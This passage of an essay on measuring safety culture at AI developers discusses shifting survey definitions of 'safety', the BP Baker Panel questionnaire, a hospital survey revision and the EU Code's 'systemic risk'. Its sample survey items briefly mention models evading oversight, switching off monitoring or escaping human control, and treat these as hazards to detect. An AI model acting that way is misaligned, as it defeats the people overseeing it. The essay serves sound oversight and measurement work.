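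The 2016 and 2019 surveys defined AI safety differently and used different questions, so the increase of about 20 points may not mean that researchers had become much more worried. In 2016, AI safety meant research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Examples included long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and policy research. In 2019, it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at "behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Researchers in 2016 said how much society should prioritise AI safety *research*, while those in 2019 said how much of a priority AI safety itself should be.

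Hardly anyone opposes making AI systems more trustworthy, and even a company that only wanted its products to work would support it. Someone who thought existential risk was science fiction could therefore have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing their mind. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, who ran the 2019 survey, called the result significant growth in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but warned that the different definitions might explain it.

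Later surveys returned to the 2016 wording, which makes a better comparison possible.

| Survey | Definition of AI safety | Number of respondents | Wanted a higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Minimising risks | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 | Robust, trustworthy and following the operator's intentions | 524 in the whole survey | 68% |
| 2022 | Minimising risks | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | Minimising risks, with or without an extra example about bias | 1,329 | 70% |

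The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the figures for 2016, 2022 and 2023. Under the same definition, support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, though the samples were small and the true increase was probably between 10 and 28 points. The new definition therefore can't explain the whole long-term rise. It might still explain much of the difference between 2016 and 2019, since nobody asked the 2016 version of the question in 2019.

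The 2023 survey also included a wording experiment, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some respondents saw a definition with an added example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The example made almost no difference to their answers (d = −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), though it might have if many researchers had been thinking only of existential risk. With 1,329 people, the experiment was large enough to rule out anything much bigger than a small effect.

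That is some evidence that an extra hazard in a definition doesn't always matter. But both versions already described AI safety broadly and gave four examples, so a fifth didn't change the meaning much. The question was also about how much society should prioritise a field of research, and people may want more research on both bias and existential risk. Employees who are asked whether managers sacrifice safety to meet launch dates have to think of what managers did, which can differ a lot between hazards.

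A question's meaning can change between years even when its wording doesn't. This one asks people to compare the ideal priority with the current one, and the current one had probably risen by 2022. A researcher who wanted "more" that year may have been asking for more than someone who gave the same answer in 2016. The phrase "potential risks of AI systems" may also have brought different risks to mind after chatbots became popular. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the researchers behind the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys tested their questions by having people think aloud as they answered, but it doesn't report what people took "AI safety research" to mean in each year. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results do not appear to be public.

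The respondents changed as well. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and attendance at both conferences grew a great deal between those years. In 2023, the researchers invited authors from six venues, but the opinions of those from the original two were very similar to the full sample's.

Another pair of questions in the same surveys shows how badly a change of definition can distort a trend. Some respondents estimated when machines would outperform humans at every *task*, and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116, though one might expect similar dates. In 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Both forecasts therefore moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years respectively. But an analyst who compared the 2022 date for tasks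 with the 2023 date for occupations would have concluded that researchers expected human-level AI 56 years later than before.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. They suggest that some of the researchers surveyed may have thought the question about occupations was about when society would adopt the machines, even though it included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If so, those respondents misread a question that contained an explicit definition and a warning, and staff may well misread a survey that contains neither.

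Public opinion polls have the same problem. Hendrix found that in five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Someone who compared the lowest figure from one month with the highest from another could report a 22-point rise in public alarm.

### What mixed readings do to evidence of validity

Differences in how employees interpret "safety" can also weaken, reverse or inflate the correlations that researchers use as evidence that a survey is valid, such as the correlation between survey scores and reports of near misses.

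The simplest distortion is a weaker correlation. Suppose that, among employees who have misalignment in mind, safety ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with some measure of the company's work on misalignment, such as how many tests a team repeated before a launch. If these employees are a fraction *p* of staff, everyone else's ratings are unrelated to the measure, and the two groups have the same averages and spread, then the correlation for the whole company is 0.5*p*. When *p* is 20%, the correlation is only 0.1, and a researcher might abandon a survey that works well for the people who understood it as intended.

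Pooling groups that read "safety" differently can reverse the correlation between survey scores and near-miss reports if the groups have different averages. Suppose half the staff are alignment researchers who think of misaligned models when they read "safety". They give an average score of 2.8 and report an average of six near misses each per year, because finding dangerous behaviour is their job. The other half think of filters, give an average score of 4.2 and report an average of two. Within each half, people who give higher scores tend to report slightly more near misses, with a correlation of 0.3. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and reports a standard deviation of 2 within each half, the correlation across the whole company is −0.23. A researcher who looked only at the company-wide figure would conclude that a better safety culture leads people to report less, even though people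 who give higher scores tend to report more in both halves.

A developer with many alignment researchers might write a more thorough plan for preventing catastrophes, yet score lower on a "safety" item because those researchers judge the company's safety by the hardest problem. With only about a dozen frontier developers to compare, one or two such companies could make outside ratings of the plans correlate negatively with the survey results, and critics could use this to dismiss either the ratings or the survey.

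Inflation is the hardest of these effects to notice, because researchers often treat a high correlation with an established questionnaire as evidence that a new one is valid. If both use the word "safety", employees will probably read it the same way in each, so those thinking of filters will score high on both and those thinking of misaligned models will score low on both. In the ten-item example, mixing two readings raised the correlation between items from 0.33 to 0.50, and it would raise the correlation between items from two different questionnaires in the same way. A researcher can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for people with each reading. If it is much lower within each group than in the full sample, much of the agreement between the questionnaires came from mixing people who read "safety" differently.

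## Writing questions that name the hazard

A company can avoid some of these distortions by stating in the questionnaire which hazard it means. Oil refining and healthcare offer two precedents.

### BP and the two kinds of refinery safety

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine its safety culture, and BP appointed and paid for one. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker.

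The panel distinguished process safety from personal safety. Process safety means preventing unintentional releases of dangerous materials or energy, which can cause fires and explosions. Personal safety means preventing injuries from hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly affect one worker at a time. Training and protective equipment do much to prevent falls, but preventing an explosion takes sound engineering, inspections and working alarms throughout the plant.

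BP had become much better at personal safety, and it mistook falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. These rates count injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 employees work in a year. If a refinery with 2,000 workers cuts its injuries from 40 a year to 20, its rate falls from 2.0 to 1.0, even if nobody has inspected a corroding pipe. The panel found that BP's reliance on such figures had created "a false sense of confidence". Managers' performance contracts and refinery staff's bonuses also relied largely on injury statistics, and before 2006 they gave no significant incentive to improve process safety.

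An AI developer could make a similar mistake if its managers took a falling rate of disallowed replies as evidence that its models wouldn't evade oversight.

The panel found no suitable questionnaire about process safety, so it wrote one. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries (72%) took the 65-item survey. The introduction explained process safety and personal safety, and stated, "This survey is about process safety, not personal safety." A page of definitions covered "process safety", "accident" and "near miss". It also defined "refinery management" and "work group", which helped respondents know whom they were judging. Many items contained the words "process safety", so even respondents who skipped the definitions would see which hazard the panel meant.

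This table shows the percentage of people in four groups who gave the critical answer to each of four items.

| Item (shortened) | Toledo operators | Toledo operations managers | Cherry Point operators | Cherry Point maintenance technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery management shows by its actions that process safety is a high priority | 54% | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| Operational pressures don't lead to cutting corners on process safety | 49% | 14% | 11% | 21% |
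| Short-term financial goals don't compromise process safety improvement | 45% | 19% | 15% | 7% |
| In my work group, process safety is secondary to production | 42% | 12% | 13% | 41% |

Operators at Toledo were far more critical than managers there or operators doing the same job at Cherry Point. The panel's interviews also found that hourly workers at Toledo widely believed production came before process safety, while few people at Cherry Point believed this. The panel concluded that BP had not established process safety as a core value across its US refineries.

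Some answers were hard to interpret even when the question named the hazard. Only 5% of Cherry Point's maintenance technicians criticised management's priorities, but 41% agreed that process safety came second in their own work group. They may have thought their group was less careful than management. But the work-group item was also the only one of the four where agreeing was a criticism, so some technicians may have ticked "agree" by mistake.

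Some items referred only to "unsafe work", which could include working on a ladder without a harness. The Baker Panel's description of the survey mentions no cognitive interviews and no check that people had read the definitions. BP's investigators had found that people at Texas City had a poor understanding of process safety, so a worker there could have rated the refinery's process safety highly because there had been few injuries. The panel also did not give a comparable group a version that said only "safety", so nobody knows how much naming the hazard changed the answers.

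The panel's questionnaire was public, but few organisations had used it two years after the panel reported, according to 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list surveyed in *The impact of the BP Baker report*. They were familiar with the panel's report and thought it important. Contra Costa Health's *Safety Culture Assessment* (2024), guidance from a county in California, still offers the questionnaire to industrial sites as an example.

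### What testing changed in the US hospital survey

In 2004, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released a survey of patient safety culture in hospitals. The questionnaire defines patient safety for respondents as preventing injuries and other harm that result from healthcare. This definition excludes injuries to staff but still covers hazards as different as infections and wrong doses.

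*Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, by Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues, describes how researchers at the company Westat revised the survey for AHRQ. They wanted to shorten it, simplify complex items and use fewer negatively worded ones. They held several rounds of cognitive interviews by telephone with a total of 30 hospital staff, who completed the survey before discussing it.

The researchers then tried the new version in 44 hospitals in 2017, randomly giving staff in each unit either the old questionnaire or the new one. Scores on the new version were 17 percentage points higher on average. A hospital that switched versions between two surveys would have appeared to improve a lot without changing anything else. In an AHRQ webcast, Ginsberg called the results "surprising", which suggests that the researchers hadn't expected them from the interviews.

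The researchers revised the survey again, restored some of the older wording and interviewed another 26 people. In a second trial, at 25 hospitals, scores on the new version were on average seven points higher on most comparable items and four points lower on a few. The researchers considered these differences small enough for hospitals to adopt the new version. They don't report which wordings they changed because of the interviews, or whether staff understood "patient safety" as defined. The hospital survey is therefore better evidence about the effects of rewording than about those of a definition.

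The new version also let people answer "Does not apply or Don't know". Up to 35% chose it on questions about passing patients between units and about reporting mistakes, and most of them had no contact with patients. Without that option, a billing clerk might have guessed, and the guess would have counted as much as a nurse's answer from experience.

AHRQ runs a database in which hospitals can compare their scores. Hospitals that take part must leave the wording of the items unchanged, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Survey*. AI developers would need a similar rule before comparing their scores, because a small change in wording could affect the scores more than a real difference between companies.

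### Rewriting the launch-date item

An AI developer has at least four ways to make "safety is never sacrificed to meet a launch date" more specific.

| Approach | New wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition at the top | "In this survey, 'safety' means preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend." The item itself stays the same. | Whether people read and remember the definition, and whose decisions they judge |
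| Named hazard | "Our executives never cut short work on keeping models under human control to meet a launch date." | What counts as cutting work short, and whether the respondent would know |
| Parallel items | "Our executives never cut short work on ___ to meet a launch date," asked about (a) preventing disallowed output, (b) preventing errors, leaks and outages, (c) preventing people from using models to cause serious harm, and (d) keeping models under human control. | Where to put harms that fit two categories or none |
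| Observable event | "In the past 12 months, did we launch a model before finishing a planned test of whether it evades oversight?" (Yes / No / Don't know) | Whether the planned tests were adequate, and why one was unfinished |

Defining "safety" at the start of the survey takes the least work because the company can keep its old items. But someone who has used the word to mean content filtering for years may accept the definition on the first screen and return to their usual meaning by the tenth. Repeating the definition above every item would help those who read it. Other terms are ambiguous too, so the company would also have to define "incident" and "the safety team".

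Naming the hazard in the survey item works even for people who skip the instructions. Plain wording is better than "misaligned models", because staff outside research may not know the term and "alignment" can refer to content policy. Even with plain wording, people might think of different failures of human control. An engineer might think of an agent that ignores an instruction to stop, while a researcher might think of a model that copies itself out of the company. A company might handle one much better than the other. Someone who thinks that models could never escape human control might also agree that work on this hazard isn't cut short, because they think there was no important work to cut.

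Parallel items best suit a company that wants to know how it handles each hazard. Everyone rates all four, so two companies' scores no longer differ just because one employs more alignment researchers. But people who see the four together may exaggerate the differences between them, or tick the same box each time to finish sooner. Some work, such as training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, fits more than one item. The company could add an example to each item and test the examples in interviews.

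The company should publish the four results separately, because any overall score depends on how much weight each hazard gets. Suppose the averages are 4.5 for disallowed output, 4.0 for reliability, 3.8 for misuse and 2.5 for human control. With equal weights, the overall score is 3.7. If human control counts for half and the others for a sixth each, it is 3.3. The right weights depend on how likely and severe each harm is, which the survey can't show.

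Questions about observable events leave less room for differing standards. Two employees who disagree about what it means to "sacrifice" safety can still agree that a test was unfinished on launch day. But only people close to the launch would know, and a truthful "yes" could identify them. If 40 people answer "yes", they may all be describing the same launch. A company that plans very few tests could also look careful because it finishes all of them.

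Event counts are hard to interpret even when people report events honestly, because a high count can reflect willingness to report as well as danger. The same is true of incident counts at AI developers. In the second hospital trial, Sorra and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of safety events staff had reported and any other part of the survey.

A company can also ask about a specific safeguard. Contra Costa Health's sample questions include one about how confident workers are "right now" that their unit's pressure relief devices aren't plugged and would work. An AI developer could ask, "If a model switched off its monitoring tonight, how confident are you that someone would notice by tomorrow?" This question contains neither "safety" nor "alignment", and staff can answer it without knowing about any past incident. However, it covers only one safeguard, and staff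 can be confident in a safeguard that doesn't work.

### Costs of being specific

The most obvious drawback of naming hazards is a longer survey. Ten items about each of four hazards make 40, as many as in the whole hospital survey. Asking each item separately about the respondent's team, management, the company and the industry would make 160, which few people would finish. A company can shorten the survey by asking each employee about two randomly chosen hazards. Each person would then answer 20 items, and with 400 respondents, each item would get about 200 answers. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error for each item's company-wide average would be about 0.17 points. Results for small teams would be much less precise.

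Long definitions take effort to use, even when they are accurate. The Baker Panel's definition of process safety listed leaks, spills, equipment malfunction, excessive pressures and temperatures, corrosion and metal fatigue. Respondents could turn back to it as they answered, and at BP the survey firm's staff held sessions where people could ask questions. An AI company employee filling in an online form between meetings would probably put less effort into understanding a definition. One sentence and an example may therefore work better than a complete definition, though a company should test this with its own staff.

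Specific items also show how little many employees know about some hazards. Suppose 60 of a company's 500 staff know how it tests whether models evade oversight, and they give the item an average score of 2.5. The other 440 don't know but assume the best and tick 4. The company's average is then 3.82, which mostly reflects guesses. If the item had a "don't know" option, the average might be close to 2.5.

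The company should also report how many people chose "don't know". Contra Costa Health describes one facility where staff treat many "Not Sure" answers as a sign that the question is faulty or that people need training. Either could be true at an AI developer. A salesperson may not need to know how the company tests for misalignment, but it would be worrying if the engineers who deploy the model didn't know.

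The Baker Panel dealt with differences in knowledge by focusing on contractors and nine groups of employees whose jobs probably exposed them to process hazards. It also withheld results for groups of fewer than 15 people to protect their anonymity. An AI developer that used the same rule would have to combine a five-person alignment team with other teams, which could hide the opinions of the people who know most about the hazard.

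The most serious drawback of naming the hazard is that whoever commissions the survey can choose it. Before the explosion, BP could have surveyed its refinery workers about slips and falls and probably received good results, since the panel considered its system for managing personal safety relatively effective. An AI developer with excellent content filters could likewise ask only about disallowed output and announce that 90% of its staff trusted its approach to safety. Such a result could mislead even if every question were clear and every answer honest. An outside sponsor, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative, could slant a survey the other way by asking only about the hazard that a company handles worst.

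A company that asks a broad question can still describe the result as evidence about whichever hazard it likes. Publishing the full questionnaire would let readers see what the company left out. The company could also commit to a list of hazards before seeing any answers, or let an outside body choose them. In BP's case, the Chemical Safety Board made its recommendation after a process accident, and the panel believed that the recommendation and its own charter required it to focus on process safety.

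### "Systemic risk" in the EU Code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "systemic risk" for the dangers it covers. In Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One of the seven example indicators is that anonymous surveys find staff "comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", aware of the channels for doing so, and able to understand the Framework, the document in which their company explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The indicators are only examples, so the Code doesn't require a survey.

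"Systemic risk" is narrower than "safety", but its definition is hard to find and harder to apply. The chapter's glossary has no entry for it and relies on the EU's AI Act for terms that the Act defines. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale among the businesses and people that rely on a model. Because this definition itself uses the word "safety", it may not tell employees which kind of safety the survey is about.

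The Code is more helpful in an appendix, where it specifies four systemic risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- strategic manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

This list mostly covers misuse and catastrophic misalignment. But signatories must also consider other possible risks, and the Code's examples include child sexual abuse material, discrimination and harm to public mental health. The Code also lists hallucination and unreliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk. A content specialist or a reliability engineer could therefore reasonably think that "systemic risk" covers their work, at least when the harm could spread widely.

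No published evidence shows whether staff at AI developers know the definition of "systemic risk". Employees who write the Framework or deal with regulators probably do. An infrastructure engineer might take the term to mean a fault that brings down many systems at once, and someone who used to work in finance might think of a crisis spreading between banks. If these employees say they are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, their answers are weak evidence of whether they would report a model that was evading oversight.

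A company could avoid the term by asking about the four specified risks separately. One item might be, "I would be comfortable reporting signs that one of our models could help someone make a biological weapon." Another could replace "help someone make a biological weapon" with "escape human control". Employees would still be imagining a situation most of them have never faced, and fear might still affect their answers.

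The other two parts of the indicator concern knowledge, which a company can test. Asking employees whether they are aware of the reporting channels shows only whether they think they are. It would be better to list several channels, including one that doesn't exist, and ask which can accept a report about a dangerous model. Similarly, an employee who agrees with "I understand our Framework" may never have opened it. The company could instead describe a test result and ask what the Framework requires before the model's release.

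Measure 8.3 doesn't specify how many staff should be comfortable raising concerns. The Baker Panel generally considered a result positive when more than 80% of answers were favourable, and thought management should pay more attention once about 20% were negative. It set a high bar because process accidents can be catastrophic. The facility described by Contra Costa Health marks an area as needing improvement only when favourable answers fall below 60%. If 70% of an AI developer's staff said they were comfortable raising concerns, the company could look healthy by the facility's standard but worrying by the Baker Panel's.

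The indicator also refers to "staff", although the measure particularly concerns people responsible for managing systemic risk. Suppose 30 of 500 employees have such a role and only 12 of them are comfortable raising concerns. If 95% of the other employees are comfortable, the company can report about 92%. A regulator should therefore ask for separate results for people in these roles, provided the group is large enough to protect their anonymity.

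### The case for keeping the broad word

Some of the disagreement about "safety" may itself be worth measuring. Culture consists of shared values and beliefs, so a company whose teams have entirely different dangers in mind may lack a common safety culture. The Baker Panel thought BP had weakened its message on process safety by promoting too many values. Only one of BP's 18 "Group values" covered health and safety. If an AI developer's executives talk constantly about preventing catastrophe but most of its staff think of content filters when they read "safety", the executives should want to know.

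Different readings of "safety" can also be harmless. A content specialist and an alignment researcher might give different examples of a safety failure but agree that either could justify delaying a launch. The broad item alone wouldn't show this, so the company would need a written probe to find out what people had in mind and further questions to learn whether they cared about each other's hazards.

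A better argument for the broad word is that some surveys are meant to measure how much priority a company gives to safety in general. Managers who punish people for bringing bad news may discourage reports about filters, outages and misaligned models alike. A broad item can also pick up worries about a hazard that nobody thought to list. The panel believed that most personal and process accidents had the same kind of underlying cause: deficiencies in the systems a facility uses to prevent them.

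The hospital survey shows that a fairly broad term can be useful. Sorra and colleagues cite studies linking higher scores on the survey's original version to fewer infections after colon surgery, fewer readmissions and fewer adverse events. But hospitals can check scores against many such outcomes, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. "Patient safety" also makes clear who might be harmed, unlike "safety" at an AI company.

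BP gives one reason to be cautious about general safety ratings, since it had improved greatly at preventing one kind of accident while neglecting another. The hospital trial gives a second reason. Hospitals where more staff rated their unit highly on patient safety also tended to score well on teamwork, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation with how well staff passed on information about patients was only 0.24. With 25 hospitals, the true figure could be considerably higher, but a good overall rating did not guarantee that staff were passing on information well.

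The broad word "safety" is suitable when a company wants to start a discussion, find out what its staff associate with the word, or learn whether people feel able to object to a decision. Survey items need to name the hazard when the results will be used to judge whether a company guards well against a particular catastrophe, to rank companies, or to show a regulator that staff would report a systemic risk. They also need to name it when a company tracks scores over time, unless the company asks staff each year to write what they mean by "safety" and checks whether the meaning has changed.

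A survey can include both broad items and items that name a hazard. The broad item and its probe should come first, because a list of hazards would suggest to respondents what "safety" should mean. If a company has several years of answers to a broad item, it can randomly give half its staff the old wording and half the new wording for one survey, as Westat did in hospitals. Answers to the old wording continue the trend, and the gap between the two halves shows how much of the apparent change comes from the new question.
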